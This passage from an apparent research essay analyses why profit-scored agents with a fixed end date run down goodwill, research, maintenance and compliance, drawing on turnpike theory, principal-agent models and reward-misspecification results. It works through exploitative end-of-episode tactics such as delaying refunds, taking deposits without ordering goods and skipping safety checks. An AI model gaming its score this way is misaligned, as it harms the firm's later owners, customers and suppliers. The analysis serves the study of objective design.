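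Wakutsu estimates that maintenance spending on American office buildings rises from about $1.00 per square foot at four years old to $2.30 at 36, then drops to $1.80 at 43. Over the same ages, rent falls from about $14.00 to $6.30. These data don't show that owners were preparing to sell, because obsolescence also reduces the return on upkeep in his model, even when there is no sale date.

The same reasoning applies to replacing a machine. In Sethi's model of a chain of machines, a new machine's resale value falls below its purchase price as soon as the firm buys it. Near the end date, a replacement has little time to earn back even that loss, and if the score doesn't count equipment, the replacement has to earn back its whole price. The agent therefore keeps an old machine running, and the next manager has to buy the replacement.

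### Research that finishes too late

A simple model in an exercise in Sethi, based on work by Phoebus Dhrymes in 1962, treats research like any other stock by adding knowledge K to an advertising model. K rises with research spending and fades at a constant rate, and the firm's production costs depend on it. If research had an immediate effect, the agent would time its last research spending as it does the service dollar.

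Research usually has a delay as well. Suppose a project costs $9,000 at the start, takes 90 days, and then adds $100 a day to profit. It needs another 90 days to repay its cost. Profit earned after T doesn't count towards the score, so the agent should start the project only if more than 180 days remain.

Suppose the agent declines the project with 150 days left. It saves $9,000 and gives up 60 days of benefits, worth $6,000, so its score rises by $3,000. If the next manager starts the project on the first day after T, the firm pays the $9,000 and loses another $9,000 in benefits during the 90-day wait. Continuation value therefore falls by $18,000, and the net loss after subtracting the agent's $3,000 gain is $15,000. This equals 150 days of benefits because declining the project delayed it by 150 days.

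Uncertain completion dates change the calculation slightly. If the same project is equally likely to take 60, 90 or 150 days, its median completion time is still 90 days, but the average is 100. The agent then needs 190 days for the expected benefits to cover the cost. Close to the end of the episode, however, uncertainty raises the expected benefits. With 100 days left, a project that takes exactly 90 days gives ten days of benefits. The uncertain one gives an average of almost 17, because finishing early adds many days of benefits and finishing late can't reduce them below zero. At $100 a day, both projects still fall far short of repaying their $9,000 cost.

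The agent cuts research late in the episode because the benefits would come after the end date, even if the project is certain to succeed. Uncertainty about the size of the gain doesn't affect an agent that maximises its expected score. It values a sure gain of $100 a day the same as an even chance of $200 a day or nothing, as long as both last for the same time.

How much cash a firm can recover depends partly on when it pays for its investments. In *CEO Arena*, by Yan and colleagues, a firm pays for a large research project upfront, so late in the episode it saves mainly by not starting new ones. Daily development spending in the final days takes effect too late to improve sales before the episode ends. But a firm can cancel unfinished capacity construction and recover the unspent part of the prepayment, minus a cancellation cost.

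### Goodwill built by advertising

In Nerlove and Arrow's model of advertising, the equation for the stock of goodwill G is

dG/dt = u − δG

where u is advertising and δ is the rate at which goodwill fades. In Sethi's version, one dollar of advertising buys one unit of goodwill, and each extra unit raises profit by less than the one before. Sethi attributes the fading to customers who drift to other brands, drawn by rivals' advertising or new products. He also cites evidence, including the work of Vidale and Wolfe, that the effects of advertising last for a while but diminish.

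A firm with no end date should hold goodwill steady at the level where the last unit earns the discount rate plus δ. It should reach that level as quickly as possible, and if it starts with more goodwill, it should stop advertising until the excess has faded. A pause in advertising in the middle of a run can therefore be good management.

With a fixed end date T, no terminal value and a sufficiently long run, the agent holds goodwill at the same level until further advertising can no longer recover its cost before T. It then stops advertising and lets goodwill fade.

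The stopping date has a simple formula if there is no discounting and profit before advertising costs rises with the square root of goodwill, a form that Sethi uses in an exercise. With n days left, the return before T on the last dollar of advertising is

2(1 − e^(−δn/2))

This equals one when n = 2 ln 2/δ. At the fading rate of 2.5% a day from *CEO Arena*, the agent stops about 55 days before the end. Goodwill then falls to one quarter of its level on that day by T.

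Suppose goodwill stands at $10,000, takes $250 of advertising a day to maintain, and yields $500 a day in profit before advertising. If the agent stops advertising 55 days early, it saves about $13,860 and loses $7,730 of that profit, so its score rises by about $6,130. Rebuilding the goodwill after T costs the firm $7,500, which leaves the firm $1,370 worse off. That is a low estimate, because in the model the next manager can rebuild all the goodwill in one day. If rebuilding took months, the firm would also lose sales in the meantime.

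The Vidale-Wolfe model, which describes market share directly, has a similar final phase. Advertising wins over customers the firm doesn't yet have, so it becomes less effective as the share grows. Existing customers gradually leave. Sethi solves the model for a firm that must finish with a given share. If the run is long and the required share is below the best steady level, the firm stops advertising early enough for its share to fall to the required level by the end date. If the required share is above the steady level, the firm advertises as heavily as it can at the end.

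### Charging loyal customers more

The Nerlove-Arrow model can't explain why an agent would raise prices near the end. In that model, price affects current sales but not later goodwill, so the firm chooses the price that earns the most profit that day. If the elasticity of demand stays the same, a product that costs $26 and is most profitable at $40 in the middle of the run is still most profitable at $40 in the last week, unless the agent has surplus stock to clear.

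Harvesting means charging existing customers more and accepting that some will leave later. Edmund Phelps and Sidney Winter gave a standard model of it in 1970. In their model, a firm that charges more than the market price loses customers gradually, because people take time to notice and find an alternative. The firm can collect a higher margin now in exchange for fewer customers later. They did not study a scoring date, but adding one to their model makes this exchange better for the firm, because the firm no longer counts the sales lost after that date.

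A hypothetical shop has 1,000 regular customers, each of whom brings in $1 of profit a day. Raising the price would add $0.50 a day per customer but drive away 2% of the remaining regulars each day. Winning a replacement costs $30. A permanent owner would not raise the price, because the daily gain of $0.50 per regular is less than the $0.60 per regular it would cost to replace those who leave. An agent with a fixed end date maximises its score by raising the price for the last 21 days and replacing nobody. This adds about $4,930 to its score and leaves the shop with 654 regulars. Replacing the other 346 costs $10,380, so the firm is about $5,450 worse off.

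Switching costs make harvesting easier still. In Paul Klemperer's models, these are the burdens a customer bears when changing supplier, such as the time needed to learn a new system. In the simplest version, which has two periods, firms set low prices in the first to attract customers, then charge them more in the second because switching costs discourage them from leaving and there are no later sales to protect. A firm that will go on trading has to weigh the gain from high prices against the new customers it could attract with lower ones. An agent with a fixed end date has less reason to consider those new customers as the date approaches.

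Contracts can delay the damage further. If customers renew each January and the agent can raise their fees in December, it collects the extra money before anyone can leave. The end-of-year accounts show higher revenue and the same number of customers, although many may cancel a few weeks later.

The agent can also spend less on customer service. In *CEO Arena*, satisfaction has a 17-day half-life, so a week of poor support moves it only about a quarter of the way to its new level, ignoring the extra weight on bad experiences. An agent that dismisses its support staff in the last week saves their full wages, while customers' choices still mostly reflect the earlier service.

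Delaying refunds also raises the score. If the shop owes a customer $500 on 28 December and pays on 5 January, the December balance is $500 higher and the next manager inherits a $500 debt. The firm gains nothing overall, and it loses future sales if the customer is annoyed enough not to return. An agent could do more damage by taking deposits for January deliveries without ordering the goods, or by selling repair contracts that the firm doesn't have the staff to honour. Both bring in cash before the end date and leave the cost of keeping the promise until afterwards.

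Penalties deter an agent from running down customer goodwill only if they fall within the scored period. Yan and colleagues attach delivery duties and penalties to large business orders, which gives an agent reason to deliver on time, but a penalty due after the last day would not affect its score. Classic advertising models leave out refunds and promises, so the argument that an agent would run down goodwill in this way rests on the timing of payments, not on a tested model of customer behaviour.

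### How the four affect one another

An agent can't get the full gain from all of these actions at once, because harvesting customer goodwill calls for higher prices and clearing surplus stock calls for lower ones. In the clearance example, a price of $44 would cut sales from 100 units to about 76, leaving 24 more unsold units to be credited at $8 each. An agent that plans to raise prices should therefore order less beforehand. If it misjudges and has too much of some goods, it may have to discount those and raise prices only on services or scarce items.

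Other actions reinforce each other. When the agent stops advertising, fewer customers come in, so it needs a smaller last order. Emptier shelves also make advertising earn less, because some of the customers it attracts can't buy what they want, so it is worth stopping sooner. Adding up separate estimates can therefore understate the run-down of stock and advertising, although it overstates the gain when the agent wants to clear stock and raise prices at the same time.

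A breakdown before the end date still costs the agent money, and the loss depends on how much stock is left. Suppose a $60 monthly service reduces a freezer's chance of failing that month from 10% to 2%, and a breakdown spoils $1,500 of food. The service prevents $120 of expected losses, so the agent should keep paying for it even in the last month. But if the agent has run its frozen stock down to a third, a breakdown spoils only $500 of food. The service then prevents only $40 of expected losses, and the agent does better to cancel it.

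## How early does the run-down begin, and does a longer episode prevent it?

In the earlier examples, the agent stopped paying for good service 28 days before the end date and for advertising 55 days before it. Those numbers depend on how fast each asset fades and how much it returns, but not on the length of the episode, so a shop scored over ten years would stop advertising as close to the end as a shop scored over one. Economists and control theorists have proved a general version of this result, called the turnpike property.

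### The turnpike property

A turnpike is an American toll motorway. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the comparison in their 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, in a chapter on how an economy should build up capital. A driver on a long trip takes minor roads to the motorway, stays on it for most of the journey, and leaves it near the destination. If the start and destination are far enough apart, they wrote, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike". The best route for a short trip may not use the motorway at all.

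For a firm, the motorway is the best steady state, the constant levels of stock, upkeep and advertising that would earn the most per day if held permanently. The best plan for a long episode moves the firm to that state, keeps it there for most of the episode, and moves it away near the end. Control theorists call this departure the leaving arc. When the objective places too little value on the assets left over, the leaving arc is the run-down phase.

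*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates the pattern with a fishery, using a model Cliff and Vincent published in 1973. The fish density x grows at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate and can't exceed 5. Profit per unit of time is 2xu − x − 2u. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. Faulwasser and Grüne solved the model for three starting densities and three slightly different horizons. In every case the owner brings the density to 2.75, holds it there, and then fishes at the maximum rate until the end.

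In the same equations, the last phase begins 0.23 units of time before the end, when the owner starts fishing at the maximum rate. This leaves a density of 1.68 and adds about 0.93 to the owner's profit. The next owner has to stop fishing for 0.18 units of time while the fish recover, which costs about 1.29, so the fishery is 0.36 worse off overall. These figures are the same for any horizon long enough for the owner to reach the steady state first.

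Many other models approach the steady state without ever reaching it exactly. The usual formal statement therefore limits the distance from it:

|x_t − x̄| ≤ C(ρ^t + ρ^(T−t))

Here x̄ is the best steady state, and C and ρ are constants that don't depend on T, with ρ below one. The first term shrinks as the firm moves away from the start, and the second grows as the end approaches. Suppose x is goodwill in dollars, C is $10,000 and ρ is 0.95 per day. Whether the run lasts one year or ten, goodwill must be within about $500 of its best steady state except in the first and last 59 days. The formula gives the maximum distance from x̄, so the actual run-down may be shorter.

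Economists, including Lionel McKenzie, developed such theorems from the 1960s onwards. In *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, Trélat and Zuazua (2025) prove one for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They also describe a simple plan that comes close to the best one: move quickly to the steady state, hold it, and then move quickly to the required final state. To strip a firm effectively, an agent can therefore run it as a permanent owner would and plan only the last stretch of the year in detail.

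### Why the run-down phase stops growing

The theorems need two main conditions. The first is controllability, which here means that the firm can reach or come close to the best steady state from any starting point. A firm without the cash to restock may be unable to.

The second, strict dissipativity, limits how much a firm can gain by departing from the steady state. Written for profits, it says that each day

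profit ≤ best steady profit + fall in Q − penalty for distance from the steady state

Q, called a storage function, measures a kind of stored value in the firm's assets. A firm can earn more than the best steady profit on a given day only by using up some of Q. Because Q has a lower limit, the total extra profit is limited, however long the episode lasts.

Faulwasser and Grüne's proof sums this inequality over the whole run. Each day spent far from the steady state carries at least a fixed penalty, while the gain from using up Q is limited. With enough such days, the total penalty would exceed any possible gain, and the firm would do better to return to the steady state. The best plan can therefore include only a limited number of these days, however long the episode. In the simplest models, the penalty comes from diminishing returns. In Trélat and Zuazua's quadratic case, for example, it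 rises with the square of the distance from a target.

These conditions explain why the firm stays near the steady state, but not why it leaves. In the fishery, the final burst of fishing occurs because an extra unit of fish has a shadow price of 1.27 in the steady state and zero at the end. A badly chosen final target can also make the firm leave. In a variant of the fishery that Faulwasser and Grüne solve, the best steady density is 3.64 but the owner has to finish at 3, so the density falls near the end.

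When the conditions fail, the middle of the run can look quite different:

- **Several good steady states.** In one of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, the best plan stays near one steady state if the horizon is shorter than about 2.3 and near another if it is longer. A business might likewise stay small in a short episode and expand in a long one.
- **Cycles.** In another example, the best plan circles around a closed loop, although the problem has only one best steady state. Over a horizon of 100, circling costs about 45.7, against 52.4 for a plan that stays near the steady state. Trélat and Zuazua also describe problems in which the best path is chaotic.
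- **A steady state at a limit.** A firm's best advertising budget may be zero, which it can't reduce further. Faulwasser and Grüne considered this kind of case largely unresolved in 2020. Li and Guglielmi (2023), in *Strict Dissipativity and turnpike for LQ Optimal Control Problems*, have since extended the theory to some problems of this kind with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Simulated markets also have random demand, and Faulwasser and Grüne noted that the general theory for random systems was still incomplete. There is therefore good reason to expect a constant run-down length in such markets, but it has not been proved for every one. Even where the run-down length is not constant, an asset that doesn't count toward the score still has a shadow price of zero on the last day, so the agent still has an incentive to neglect it.

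Conversely, Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues (2015) show in *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* that if the best plans have a turnpike at a steady state, operating at that state is optimal in the long run. The middle of a well-planned long episode can therefore indicate how a permanent owner would run the firm.

### What a longer episode changes

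The advertising example in the previous section used a longer episode. The agent stopped advertising 55 days before the end, which left the firm $1,370 worse off.

| Episode length | Days without advertising | Share of the episode | Loss to the firm | Loss per scored day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 55 | 55% | $1,370 | $13.70 |
| 1 year | 55 | 15% | $1,370 | $3.75 |
| 1,000 days | 55 | 5.5% | $1,370 | $1.37 |
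| 10 years | 55 | 1.5% | $1,370 | $0.38 |

A longer episode makes the run-down smaller in any average over the run, but the next manager takes over a firm in the same condition as after a shorter one. A longer episode does help a firm that would otherwise face repeated end dates. Ten one-year episodes in a row would cost this firm $13,700, compared with $1,370 for a single ten-year episode.

A longer episode also makes slow investments worthwhile early in the run. The 90-day research project in the previous section needed 180 days to repay its cost, so the agent would never start it in a 150-day episode. In a 500-day episode, the agent could start it at any time in the first 320 days, but the last 180 days would still be too late.

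### A calendar of last worthwhile dates

The table uses the delays that Yan and colleagues publish for *CEO Arena* to show how early each investment becomes pointless. It gives the latest day an investment can start and still normally finish by day 500. Advertising has no such delay, so its row gives the last day on which a dollar that would eventually return $2 can still earn back its cost. The dollar breaks even once half of that return has arrived, which takes about one half-life of goodwill.

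| Investment | Delay or half-life | Last possible date | Final part of the run closed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | 5, 7 or 10 days | Day 495, 493 or 490 | 1% to 2% |
| Daily product development | 7 days | Day 493 | 1.4% |
| Advertising | Half-life of about 27 days | Day 472 | About 6% |
| Extra capacity | 21, 35 or 49 days | Day 479, 465 or 451 | 4% to 10% |
| Research projects | Medians of 45, 90 and 150 days | Day 455, 410 or 350 | 9%, 18% or 30% |

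The agents make decisions once a week, so their last chance to act may come up to six days earlier. The research dates are also uncertain. Under the simulator's rules, a project with a median duration of 150 days has about an 87% chance of finishing in time if it starts on day 300, 50% if it starts on day 350, and about 19% if it starts on day 380.

Except for advertising, these dates allow time for an investment to be completed but not to earn back its cost, so the closed periods are lower bounds. The slowest research project costs $75,000 and takes 150 days. If it added $400 a day to profit, an invented figure, it would need 188 days after completion to break even, ignoring the slow loss of knowledge. The agent would then have to start it by day 162, so starting it in the last two-thirds of the run would lose money. Even if the agent started it on the first day, the project would have to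 add about $214 a day to repay its cost by day 500.

A capacity expansion must also be finished well before the episode ends to repay its cost. The first expansion costs $12,000 and adds $130 a day in overheads. Suppose it lets the firm sell ten more units a day of the $75 product, each of which earns $27 above its purchase cost. The expansion then brings in a net $140 a day and takes 86 days to repay its cost, after 21 days of construction. The firm must therefore start by day 393 to recover the cost, although an expansion started as late as day 479 would still be finished before the episode ends.

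Some ways of running a firm down are also unprofitable if the agent starts them too late. Reversing that expansion costs $1,000 and takes seven days, after which the firm saves the $130 a day. The agent therefore has to order the reversal at least 15 days before the end to gain from it, even if the firm loses no sales.

The run-down thus begins at different times for different kinds of spending. A profit-maximising agent could stop launching the slowest research projects before the middle of the run, cut advertising in the last two months, and keep ordering stock until the final fortnight.

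### End effects and rolling plans

Operations planners call the same distortion an end effect. Richard Grinold addressed it in 1983 in work on multi-period planning models. Suppose a factory uses a 12-month model to decide when to buy machines and how much to produce. Unless the model assigns a value to the machines and stock left at the end, a factory that follows its plan will buy no machines in month 11 and empty the warehouse in month 12, although it will still have customers in month 13.

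One remedy is to plan on a rolling horizon. The factory makes a 12-month plan, carries out only the first month, and then makes a new 12-month plan. It never reaches the last months of any plan, where the distortion is greatest. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Faulwasser and Grüne explain that, in many problems with a turnpike, errors far ahead in a plan have very little effect on its first steps. In such problems, the zero value at the end of the plan hardly affects what the factory does this month.

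If the planning window is too short, however, the firm neglects its service throughout its life instead of only in the last few weeks. Suppose the shop plans 30 days ahead and makes a new plan each week. The service that returns $2 per dollar takes 28 days to repay its cost, so each plan includes it only on the first two evenings, and the shop never provides it more than two evenings a week. With a 35-day window, the shop provides it every evening. The service that returns $1.25 per dollar needs a 71-day window.

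Rolling plans also stop helping if the score has a fixed end date. In Faulwasser and Grüne's procedure, the planning window shortens once it would extend past the final date. The last plans then all end on that date, and the agent carries them out in full, including the leaving arc. Weekly planning alone does not protect a firm in *CEO Arena*, because an agent that counts profit only up to day 500 has seven fewer days to consider each week. To avoid the run-down, the agent would have to keep planning beyond day 500 and count what the firm would earn after that date.

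## Which unpriced intangibles are most exposed?

The dates calculated for *CEO Arena* show that slow investments stop being profitable long before fast ones. An asset's exposure to stripping depends on more than speed. It is greatest when the score gives the asset no terminal value, cutting spending on it frees cash at once, and the harm is hard to observe and slow to reach scored revenue. Each of these conditions follows from the theory, but combining them into a single ranking is an inference that tests on agents have yet to confirm.

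### Four features of an exposed asset

An asset with no terminal value has a shadow price of zero on the last day. If a cashier's training adds nothing to the final score, the agent has no reason to pay for it that day, however valuable it was earlier in the episode.

For an asset to be exposed, cutting it must also save money before the end date. The agent can cancel next week's newspaper advertisement and keep the cash. It gains less by dismissing an employee with a 30-day notice period. Dismissing her on 10 December saves no December wages, and dismissing her in October reduces the shop's sales in November and December, which still count towards the agent's profit.

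A delay before the harm appears lengthens the period in which cutting spending raises the agent's score. The service that returns $2 per dollar repays its cost in 28 days. If its effect started 60 days later, as it might with staff training, the payback time would rise to 88 days. An agent that withheld $100 a day for the last 88 days would then raise its score by about $7,260, compared with $1,260 from withholding it for the last 28 days with no delay. The continuing firm's net loss would rise from $2,800 to $8,800.

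An exact planner would strip an asset just as readily whether the harm was visible or hidden, but visible harm gives the owner a chance to add the asset to the score, forbid the cut or intervene in time. Visibility may also matter to an agent that learns from its own records. If sales fall five months after a cut and demand varies at random, the agent may never link the fall to the cut, and could undervalue the asset even in the middle of an episode.

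### Eight assets compared

The table applies these features to a small firm that keeps trading after the end date, and lists the most exposed assets first. A score that counts only cash gives all eight a terminal value of zero, so the second column shows whether a designer could easily find a price for each. The delays for research, awareness and satisfaction are settings in *CEO Arena*, and the other entries are judgements.

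| Asset | Easy to price? | Cash freed by cutting it | When scored revenue suffers | Can the owner see the harm? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in progress | No | At once, unless prepaid | After the project would have finished (medians of 45 to 150 days) | Rarely | Very high |
| Documentation and data quality | No | At once, in staff hours | Months later, often when someone leaves | Rarely | Very high |
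| Staff skill | No | At once for training, later for dismissals | Over months | With difficulty | High |
| Brand awareness | Seldom | At once | Over weeks (half-life of about 27 days) | Through surveys | High |
| Compliance | No | At once | Only if an inspection or accident comes in time | Rarely, until an inspection | High near the end |
| Customer loyalty | Seldom | At once, through higher prices or less support | Over weeks (satisfaction has a half-life of 17 days) | Through complaints and repeat sales | Medium to high |
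| Supplier trust | No | At once, through late payment | At the next order | Through complaints and worse terms | Medium, then high after the last order |
| Equipment condition | Often, from resale prices | At once | At the next breakdown | Through an engineer's inspection | Medium |

The ranking reflects how readily an agent would cut each asset, not how much the firm would lose. Documentation is near the top, although a small shop may spend only a few hours a month on it. Equipment is at the bottom, but a neglected cold store could cost the firm more than all the missing documentation.

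An asset can also become more exposed during the episode. In June, an agent running a shop risks a missed July delivery if it pays its wholesaler late. Once the agent has placed its last order, it has no further use for the wholesaler's trust. Delaying a $5,000 payment until January, after the episode ends, then adds $5,000 to its cash score.

### Why some assets are partly protected

In the market that Yan and colleagues built, each product failure costs the agent $12 within days. Failures also reduce future demand, but that harm comes later, so it gives the agent less reason to prevent them as the end of the episode approaches.

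Suppose the first $10 of daily reliability spending prevents two failures, a further $20 prevents one more, and each failure costs $15 in later sales on top of an immediate $12. The spending and later-sales figures are invented. In the middle of the run, the further $20 saves $27 and is worth spending. On the last day it saves only $12, so the agent drops it but keeps spending the first $10, which saves $24 immediately. The immediate harm therefore protects only the part of the spending that it can justify on its own.

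Compliance has weaker protection because the harm from neglecting it may never arrive. For example, suppose a shop that skips a $400 safety check must pay a $10,000 fine if an inspector calls, and the chance of a visit is 1% a month. The expected fine is $490 with five months left, so the agent should pay for the check, but it falls to $394 with four months left, and the agent then scores more on average by skipping it. No inspector comes in about 96% of those four-month periods, so the accounts show only a saving.

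### What the accounts leave out

A score based on accounting profit exposes different assets from a score based on cash. Accountants record some spending as an asset and charge it against profit gradually as the firm uses the asset up, but treat other spending as an expense, which reduces profit immediately.

Most spending on intangibles belongs to the second group. The international standard IAS 38 requires firms to expense research. They must record later development costs as an asset, but only if the project meets conditions that include technical feasibility and probable future benefits. The standard also bars firms from recording brands and customer lists they have built themselves, and treats advertising and training as expenses. The American standard, ASC 730, generally requires firms to expense both research and development, with separate rules for some software and for research acquired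 with another company.

Suppose the grocery spends $10,000 on 1 December, and the spending brings in no extra sales before the year ends:

| What the shop buys | Change in December's accounting profit | Change in a cash-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| A freezer with a five-year life | −$167 | −$10,000 |
| Stock still unsold on 31 December | $0 | −$10,000 |

Cutting the training raises accounting profit by the full $10,000, because no asset in the accounts loses value as a result. Refusing to buy the freezer raises December's profit by only $167, and leaving the shelves empty doesn't raise it at all. An agent scored on accounting profit would have far less reason to run down its stock than one scored on cash, but just as much reason to cancel training, research and advertising. It could also gain by skipping repairs, since routine maintenance is normally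 an expense too. Paying the wholesaler late would no longer help, because the accounts include the bill whether or not the shop has paid it.

### Effort moves to what the firm measures

Economists study such gaps as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) sets the rewards for another (the agent) whose work it can't fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides her attention between producing goods for sale and looking after an asset. The firm can measure her output, perhaps with some error, but not the change in the asset's value.

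The result assumes that the strain on the employee depends only on her total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. It also assumes that she is content to work up to a certain amount without extra pay, that her pay is a fixed sum plus a constant commission on measured output, and that the firm does better if she divides her time between the tasks than if she does only one.

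Under these conditions, the best commission is zero. Any positive commission makes an hour of production worth more to the worker than an hour of care, so she stops looking after the asset altogether. With a fixed wage, she is indifferent between the tasks and willing to divide her time as the firm asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can also be best for a builder whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

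The conclusion is milder when production and care of the asset compete only in part. Suppose the firm measures output without error, the employee takes some care of the asset without being paid for it, and each extra unit of production displaces 0.6 units of care. If a unit of either is worth $1 to the firm, each extra unit of production adds only 40 cents after subtracting the lost care. Their formula then sets the commission at 40 cents per unit, whereas an owner who ignored the asset would pay $1.

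Holmstrom and Milgrom name customer goodwill as an asset that a sales force builds but the firm can't measure. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees own the returns from their restaurants and keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. This difference fits their theory, but the chains may have had other reasons for it.

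Unlike this employee, a software agent doesn't tire, and the scarce resource it divides between current sales and long-term assets is mostly the firm's cash. The remedy doesn't work for the agent, because an agent trained only to maximise reward learns nothing useful from a reward that is the same whatever it does. The model also has no end date. But a strong reward for a measured result has the same effect on a competing unmeasured result for the agent as for the employee.

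### Optimising an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a similar result for an artificial agent without assuming that it dislikes effort. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The agent receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the objective's value for as long as it can.

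In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and score higher. They add that such a state is not necessarily bad for the person, since the gains may outweigh the losses.

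The second theorem gives two conditions under which the agent eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. First, for any level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason this holds, because further gains in the scored attributes become worth less than the losses elsewhere. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

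The paper gives a simple example of a recommendation system with four attributes. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only two attributes and none can fall below zero, the agent raises those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero. Welfare is then about 14.1, almost 30% lower. The floor at zero limits the loss, which is why the second theorem needs attributes that can fall much further.

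A firm with a fixed end date only partly satisfies these assumptions. The score doesn't count goodwill, but it does count the cash that goodwill brings in, so the agent has reason to maintain goodwill for most of the episode. Goodwill becomes an omitted attribute in the theorem's sense only near the end. The time limit also restricts the damage, since goodwill that fades by 2.5% a day still has a quarter of its value after 55 days of neglect. The first theorem therefore describes which way the agent moves near the end, but the unlimited loss in the second does not occur in a short run-down.

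*CEO Arena*'s score leaves out some assets and everything after the end date. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls the second kind of error incorrect scope, meaning that the objective measures the right things but over a restricted domain. Adding more assets to the score corrects the first omission, but it corrects the second only if their values reflect what they will earn after the end date. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing a reward function as closely related to the principal-agent problem from economics.

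### What managers cut first

Human managers also face dates on which others judge their results. Studies of their behaviour can't establish what a software agent would do, but they suggest which budgets are easiest to cut.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of financial executives at 401 firms, with a response rate of 10.4%. Of these executives, 79.9% agreed that their firm might reduce discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance if it seemed likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter, and 55.3% that it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 20.2% agreed that it might sell investments or other assets to book a gain, and 7.9% that it might alter accounting assumptions. The question grouped research, advertising and maintenance together, so the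 answers can't show which is cut first. In interviews, executives also mentioned hiring, travel and software.

Graham and colleagues also described a project that would return 16% to a firm whose capital cost 12%. The average stated probability of accepting it was 80% if the firm would still meet analysts' profit forecast, and 59% if the project would make it fall ten cents a share short. One executive they interviewed said that auditors can question a firm's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions, which supports the idea that cuts are attractive partly because outsiders can't judge them. These answers concern hypothetical cases, and Graham and colleagues note that beliefs may not match actions. They also suggest that recent accounting scandals and the new rules that followed may have changed which method managers prefer, or that managers may be more willing to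 admit to spending cuts than to accounting changes.

A chief executive's departure is closer to a fixed end date. In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives of firms in research-intensive industries spent less on research in their final years. The effect was smaller for those who owned more of the firm's shares, whose price depends on profits after they leave. The abstract, which also appears under the title *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012), reports no sign of a similar cut in investment that accountants record as an asset. We would expect this pattern if the executives were trying to raise accounting profit.

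Other researchers dispute the finding. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* started from the same hypothesis but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, also found no fall in research spending in those years. A master's thesis by Lammertink (2022), *The CEO career horizon problem*, calls recent results mixed and cites a 2011 paper by Cazier that attributes them to bias in comparisons between firms. For example, if firms with older chief executives always spend less on research, comparing them with other firms can make a permanent difference look like a late cut.

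Even if the cuts are real, their cause is uncertain. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* accepts that chief executives cut research before retirement but doubts that the cuts go unnoticed, because firms publish their research spending. It cites a 2004 study by Cheng in which pay committees adjusted contracts to deter such cuts. Shareholders can see the budget but may not be able to tell whether a cancelled project would have succeeded, so publishing the spending solves only part of the problem.

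*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) examines quarters in which a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest, meaning that the executive became free to sell them. This avoids comparing executives near retirement with everyone else. Firms had usually granted the shares and options several years earlier, so the vesting date was unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. When the vesting amount was one standard deviation higher, growth in research plus net capital spending, measured against total assets, was an annualised 0.2% lower. Edmans and colleagues put this at 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

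Growth in both research and capital spending fell, so this result doesn't single out expensed intangibles. A study of fixed-term chief executive contracts, described by the magazine strategy+business, doesn't single them out either. These contracts are the nearest human parallel to a fixed horizon because they give the chief executive a known last day. Investment was 8% lower in the second-to-last year of the contract than in the year before, and it fell another 9% in the last year.

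Neither result proves that the firms were worse off. Edmans (2019) notes in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* how hard it is to show that cutting investment erodes long-term value, since some of the cancelled projects may not have been worth their cost.

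## What do trained reinforcement-learning agents do near the end of an episode?

The calculations so far assume an agent that solves its planning problem exactly. A trained agent instead runs the simulated firm many times, at first almost at random, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever earned more. It can still learn to run assets down. Researchers have seen this with inventory in a simulated supply chain, but there is much less evidence about other assets.

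### How training produces the effect

Many training methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After each step, a typical method moves its estimate for the current state towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × estimated value of the next state

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the method uses one of its own estimates to improve another. At the last step of an episode, the target is the last reward alone if the task is over (termination), but it should keep its second term, the estimated value of the next state, if only a time limit stopped the run (truncation).

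Suppose that on the last evening the grocery can pay $26 for an item that it would sell for $40 the next day. With no discounting, the target for ordering the item is −$26 + $40 = $14 if the method treats the time limit as a truncation, and −$26 if it treats the limit as a termination. The target for doing nothing is zero in both cases, so the agent learns to order under truncation and to leave the shelf empty under termination.

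The last evening's estimates then feed into the targets for the evening before, and so on back through the episode. With enough training, the agent approximates the backward induction described earlier without anyone writing down the firm's equations. A final value of zero is correct for maximising profit by day T, and is a mistake only if the designer wants a policy for a firm that carries on after that.

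### Agents with and without a clock

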